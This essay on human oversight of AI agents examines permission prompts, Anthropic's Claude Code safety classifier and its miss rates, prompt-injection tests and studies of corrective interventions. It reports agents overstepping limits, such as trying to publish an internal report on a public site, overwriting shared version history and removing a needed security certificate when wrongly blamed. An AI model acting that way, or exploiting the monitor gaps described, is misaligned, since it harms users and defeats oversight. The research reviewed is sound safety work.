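Article 14 gives people the power to stop a high-risk system, but that power improves results only if they use it at the right moments and the work goes better afterwards. Most of the evidence on either point comes from agents that write and run code. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions agents take through Anthropic's public programming interface, according to *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder's news report on a study Anthropic published in February 2026. Results may differ for agents that book hotels and pay bills.

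### Approving commands one at a time

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because an attentive user would also approve 97 out of 100 commands if 97 were safe. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them for approval, so they evidently read some requests closely, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with. Many users avoid some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with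 permission checks switched off.

To find out whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing dangerous would run if they approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. An automated classifier that Anthropic had built to replace the prompts blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

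The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused 6 that it let through. The other two figures follow from these:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier let it through |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Together, the classifier and a person reviewing commands would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

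The testers also refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people. It looks like approval fatigue, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose from a bad command. Ana would probably look harder at a payment from her own account. But the testers knew someone was watching, which should have made them more careful than usual.

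### How far to trust an automated check

The classifier is a language model that checks a proposed action before the agent carries it out. Harmless actions, such as reading a file, and edits inside the user's project skip this check. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user for approval.

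In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site instead. A classifier blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. The override probably improved the result, and it had little downside.

The classifier decides in two passes. A fast pass leans towards blocking, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the fast pass flagged. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the fast pass alone would have blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees and missed 6.6% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached. Adding the slower pass cut false stops to 0.4% but raised missed stops to 17%. The rates for missed stops are rough because they come from only 52 cases.

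In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent overwrites the shared record of earlier versions. The difficulty in such cases is deciding what a short instruction authorises. In an independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the system missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped when requests were deliberately unclear about the scope or risk of the job. They attribute this result to a different workload, not to an error in Anthropic's figures.

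Anthropic was measuring its own product, and it announced these results along with its decision to make the classifier the default for most subscribers. The 89% figure is for clearly dangerous commands, which are the easiest to catch. Anthropic also had outside firms test the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tried 720 times to hijack three Claude models with hidden instructions while the classifier was on, and never succeeded. But the attacks worked only 0.09% of the time with the permission checks off, so that result is mostly due to the models' own resistance to the attacks.

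Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. This supports the experiment only weakly, because users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different jobs, and because another AI model graded the harm. Users also chose whether to adopt the classifier in the company's finding that business users who did so complete about 25% more code changes, and keen users may adopt new features sooner.

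Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even after an experiment in which people missed six out of seven dangerous commands. The advice makes sense if people review one important change much more carefully than they do when clicking through fifty prompts. Some evidence for this comes from the invoice experiment by Hossain and colleagues, in which people refused about three quarters of unsafe requests when the display spelled out the consequence.

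### Ana's approval at the testers' rate

Suppose Ana reads her agent's questions no more carefully than the testers read their prompts. Then q, the probability that she catches a wrong action, is 0.136. By the rule for when a question is worth the interruption, asking her is better than acting only if the probability of error, p, is above k / (q × h), where k is the $2 cost of the question and h is the harm. For the hotel booking and the transfer, that gives

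2 / (0.136 × 15) ≈ 0.98

2 / (0.136 × 4,000) ≈ 0.004

The agent therefore has practically no reason to ask about the booking. If the booking is more likely right than wrong, the agent should make it, and if it is 98% likely to be wrong, the agent should drop it without troubling her. For the transfer, a $2 question is so cheap compared with $4,000 that it is worth asking even a careless reader. But holding the payment until the next day soon becomes better than asking:

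| Wrong transfers that Ana catches | Send without asking | Ask | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% (testers early in a session) | below 0.3% | 0.3% to 1.1% | above 1.1% |
| 13.6% (testers overall) | below 0.4% | 0.4% to 1.1% | above 1.1% |
| 5% (testers after 50 prompts) | below 1% | never | above 1% |

If the transfer has a 5% chance of being wrong, sending it loses her $200 on average, and asking her first reduces that only to about $175. Holding it costs $38. Once she is as tired as the testers were after 50 prompts, asking is never the best choice. In the off-switch game, an agent benefits from deferring even to a user who is wrong 40% of the time, but in that game, asking has no downside.

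A free automatic check that caught 89% of wrong transfers would reduce the average loss to $22, ignoring any correct transfers it stopped by mistake. Probably no check could do so well on payments, because a wrong transfer consists of a name and an amount, just like a correct one, whereas a command that deletes a database looks dangerous.

This only illustrates the rule, because the rates come from people checking commands in a test environment. Ana's rate may differ from theirs, since she may recognise her plumber's name at once.

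### Interrupting instead of approving

People who no longer approve each action may still be supervising the agent. In Anthropic's February 2026 study, new users of Claude Code had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But the more experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work it does before handing back to the user), compared with 5% for new users.

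Anthropic thinks users change their strategy as they gain experience. They start by checking each step beforehand, so they have little need to interrupt, and later let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but experienced users may also set harder tasks, which go wrong more often. And people who found the agent unreliable may have given up long before their 750th session.

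The Decoder lists the commonest reasons for interrupting:

| Reason | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user already had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| The user had changed the requirements | 5% |

The last three rows add up to 19%, and in those cases the agent may have done nothing wrong. A system that let users stop the agent only when it had made an error would have refused these users, which is a practical argument for letting people override at will.

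On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask a question more often than people interrupted it. It asked for approval in only 11% of these pauses. In 35%, it offered the user a choice between approaches, so she was deciding what she wanted and not just whether a command was safe.

Among actions taken through the programming interface, 87% had some human oversight when the task was simple, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% did when it was complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic argues against rules requiring approval for every action, saying they would slow people down without necessarily making anything safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its testers' behaviour supports it.

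These figures measure how often people step in. They don't measure whether the work turned out better when they did.

### When a correction makes the work worse

An intervention can rescue a task that would have failed, but it can also spoil one that was going well. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured both effects by running agents on the same tasks with and without a critic. The critic was a second AI model, not a person, and it stepped in when it detected signs of failure.

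Let p be the share of tasks on which the agent fails when left alone, r the share of those failing runs that intervention rescues, and d the share of good runs that it spoils. The critic then changes the success rate by

p × r − (1 − p) × d

This is positive only when

p > d / (r + d)

The condition has the same form as the intervention threshold. The damage to good runs, d, replaces the harm a false stop causes, and the benefit to bad runs, r, replaces the harm a stop prevents.

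In one trial, a small model called Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of the simulated household chores it attempted. The critic turned about 12% of its failing runs into successes and about 56% of its successful runs into failures. At those rates, intervention helps only if the model fails more than 0.56 / 0.68, or about 82%, of the time, so it should have helped here. Out of 1,000 tasks, the critic would fix about 107 of the 890 failures and ruin about 62 of the 110 successes, a net gain of about 45 tasks.

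The critic helped slightly in practice. On the full set of 202 chores, the clearest improvement was 2.8 percentage points. But the agent it helped failed nine times in ten, and few people would give a job to an agent that unreliable. If the agent had failed only half the time and the other two rates had stayed the same, the critic would have lowered its success rate by 22 points.

Agents that usually succeeded did no better with a critic, and some did much worse. On questions that require combining several facts, the model MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded 64% of the time alone, but only 38% of the time with a critic that could undo its latest action and make it try again. GLM-4.7 lost little or nothing under the same arrangement.

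The critic predicted failure well. Given a step from a failing run and a step from a successful one, it rated the first as riskier about 94% of the time. But Qwen-3-8B answered 57% of the questions correctly alone and only 51% with the critic, little better than the 49% it managed when interventions came at random just as often. Even a critic that intervened only in runs certain to fail would have raised accuracy by just 4 to 8 points.

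Vasudev and colleagues traced nearly all of the harm to interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was about to succeed. After the critic undid its action, the agent often abandoned a correct answer and began an unnecessary search. That triggered more interventions, until the critic had used all three allowed per run. By then the agent often failed to recover, even with plenty of steps left. Explaining the problem didn't reliably help either. When the critic gave an explanation specific to the task instead of a generic warning, Qwen-3-8B did somewhat better, but MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 37% to 25%.

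They recommend testing a critic on 50 to 100 tasks before relying on it, and not using it in the first two steps. If it makes good runs fail at a higher rate than it makes bad runs succeed, they think it is usually better to let the agent do the whole job more than once and pick the best result. Always picking the better of two attempts would have gained the models about 7 to 11 points. Repeating the job would work well for a draft letter but not for a payment, because Ana can't send two transfers and then choose between them.

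It is unclear how much of this applies to human overrides. The study covered three models, one software framework and a single small critic that could do little more than signal that something was wrong. A user who knows what she wants can say what to change, so her overrides should rescue more failing runs. When Zou and colleagues gave agents mistaken requests, most were almost certain to fail without a correction, so nearly any useful correction was worth making.

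The condition also counts only whether the agent finishes its task. When Ana refuses a fraudulent transfer, she prevents the loss even if the agent handles the refusal badly and finishes nothing else that evening. The paradox is therefore a good reason to be careful about correcting an agent mid-task, but a much weaker reason to let a harmful action go ahead.

### Agents that damage correct work when blamed

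*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when they are blamed for a fault they didn't cause. In each of its 365 tasks, the agent's work was correct, but someone or something blamed it for a later problem. The agent could see good evidence that its work was right, but it couldn't reach the fact that would settle the matter, which might be on another company's system, for example. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for that fact.

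In one task, a manager blames a website's security certificate for an error and asks the agent to resolve the problem. There is no replacement certificate, so removing the current one would cut off secure access to the site. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised this but removed the certificate anyway. Three other models, given the same evidence, kept the certificate and asked for the provider to check it.

Across 14 models, the share of runs in which the agent damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.06% for MiniMax-M2.7. Weaker models tended to accept the blame and then make the damaging change. Stronger models damaged the work less often, but when they did, they had often already found the evidence in their favour. Claude Opus 5 damaged the work in about 20% of runs, and in nearly three fifths of those it had cited that evidence first.

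The software around the model also affected the results. Grok 4.5 damaged correct work in 27% of runs in Claude Code and 43% in OpenCode. Agents were also somewhat worse at using the evidence when they had just finished and checked the work themselves.

None of the accusations told the agent what to change (nobody ordered GPT-5.6 Sol to remove the certificate, for example), so they aren't quite overrides. But they show that a user's mistaken complaint can do more damage than she intended. If Ana wrongly accuses her agent of booking the wrong dates, she probably wants it to check the booking, but it may cancel a non-refundable room instead.

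Mao and colleagues tried three remedies on two of the models, which together had damaged the work in 42% of runs:

| Remedy | Runs with damage |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| A written rule that the agent needs new, checkable evidence before it reverses verified work | 13% |
| A program that holds irreversible actions until the agent cites such evidence or the user confirms again | 12% |
| The same program, active only when the agent seems to be giving in or ignoring the evidence | 11% |

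This gives some support to the view that an agent should question a doubtful instruction before acting on it. Under the second remedy, the user can still get her way by confirming the instruction. But every accusation in the test was false, so an agent that ignored all complaints would have got a perfect score. The results don't show how often the same remedies would get in the way of a user who was right. The written rule carries the most risk of this, because a user may have a good reason that the agent can't check.

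### When people take over

What prompts people to override an agent is a separate question from whether the override helps. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot as it learned three object-handling tasks, and they could take control whenever they liked.

These participants took over after progress had stalled for a while or gone backwards. The robot's moves were about as good when they took over as when they didn't, although designers of such systems often assume that people step in when the robot makes a bad move. The participants' corrections were often poor, and on average they were worse than the moves a fully trained robot would have made in the same position and worse than the moves people made when demonstrating the task.

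An override can contain useful information even if the person who made it chose the wrong action. Teegavarapu and colleagues developed a training method that treats a correction as a hint about what to try, without requiring the robot to copy it closely. Robots trained this way had success rates 10% to 50% higher than those trained by competing methods.

Eight people supervising a simulated robot can't establish much about software agents, but the pattern fits the coding study, in which slow or stuck agents were the second most common reason for interrupting. If people mostly respond to stalled progress, Ana will notice when her agent has spent ten minutes on a hotel's booking page, but she may not notice a wrong transfer, because it goes through without delay. That would also help explain why experienced users think the most severe failures are the hardest to notice. An alert for high-stakes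 actions would be more useful to Ana than an alert for delays.

### What users want from delegation

In *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*, Mihale-Wilson (2025) asked 305 people about 23 everyday situations in which an AI assistant might step in. Participants broadly accepted mild guidance and consistently resisted fully autonomous actions, but they didn't always see those actions as reducing their autonomy. Users' sense of control may therefore be a poor guide to how much control they have.

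This resistance contrasts with the behaviour of Claude Code's users, many of whom switch off the permission checks. The difference may come from the tasks, since programmers can usually restore an earlier version of a file. People may also value control more when they imagine a situation than when they have to answer dozens of prompts a day.

In Mittal and colleagues' survey of 73 experienced users, participants rated needless questions as much less severe than overreach. On a scale from 1 to 5, asking unnecessarily averaged 1.93, compared with 4.24 for bypassing a security control. This is only limited support for an agent that asks too much, because each participant was rating a single incident and the burden of questions comes from their number. One Reddit user complained of having to "babysit" an agent so closely that the work took several times longer than doing it alone.

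Participants who had experienced a type of failure rated it as less serious than those who had only imagined it, and were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned that the damage is manageable, although the survey would have missed anyone who stopped using agents after a disaster. People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest restricting the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced one more often suggested clearer instructions or more manual checking. Restricting permissions is safer when the stakes are high, because the Replit agent and OpenClaw both ignored or lost clear instructions, and checking the work afterwards can't recover an irreversible payment.

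Mittal and colleagues suggest that users oversee the terms of a delegation instead of approving each action. Before a consequential job, the agent could show a preview of everything it plans to do. Ana might see that her agent plans to book a room, pay her tax and send $4,000 to someone she has never paid, and she could remove the last item. While the agent worked, the display would group its actions by goal so that she could see when it was moving away from what she had asked for.

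The researchers haven't tested this design. Users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, which suggests that people engage with a proposal for a whole job, but Anthropic doesn't report how many dangerous plans users rejected or how many they approved.
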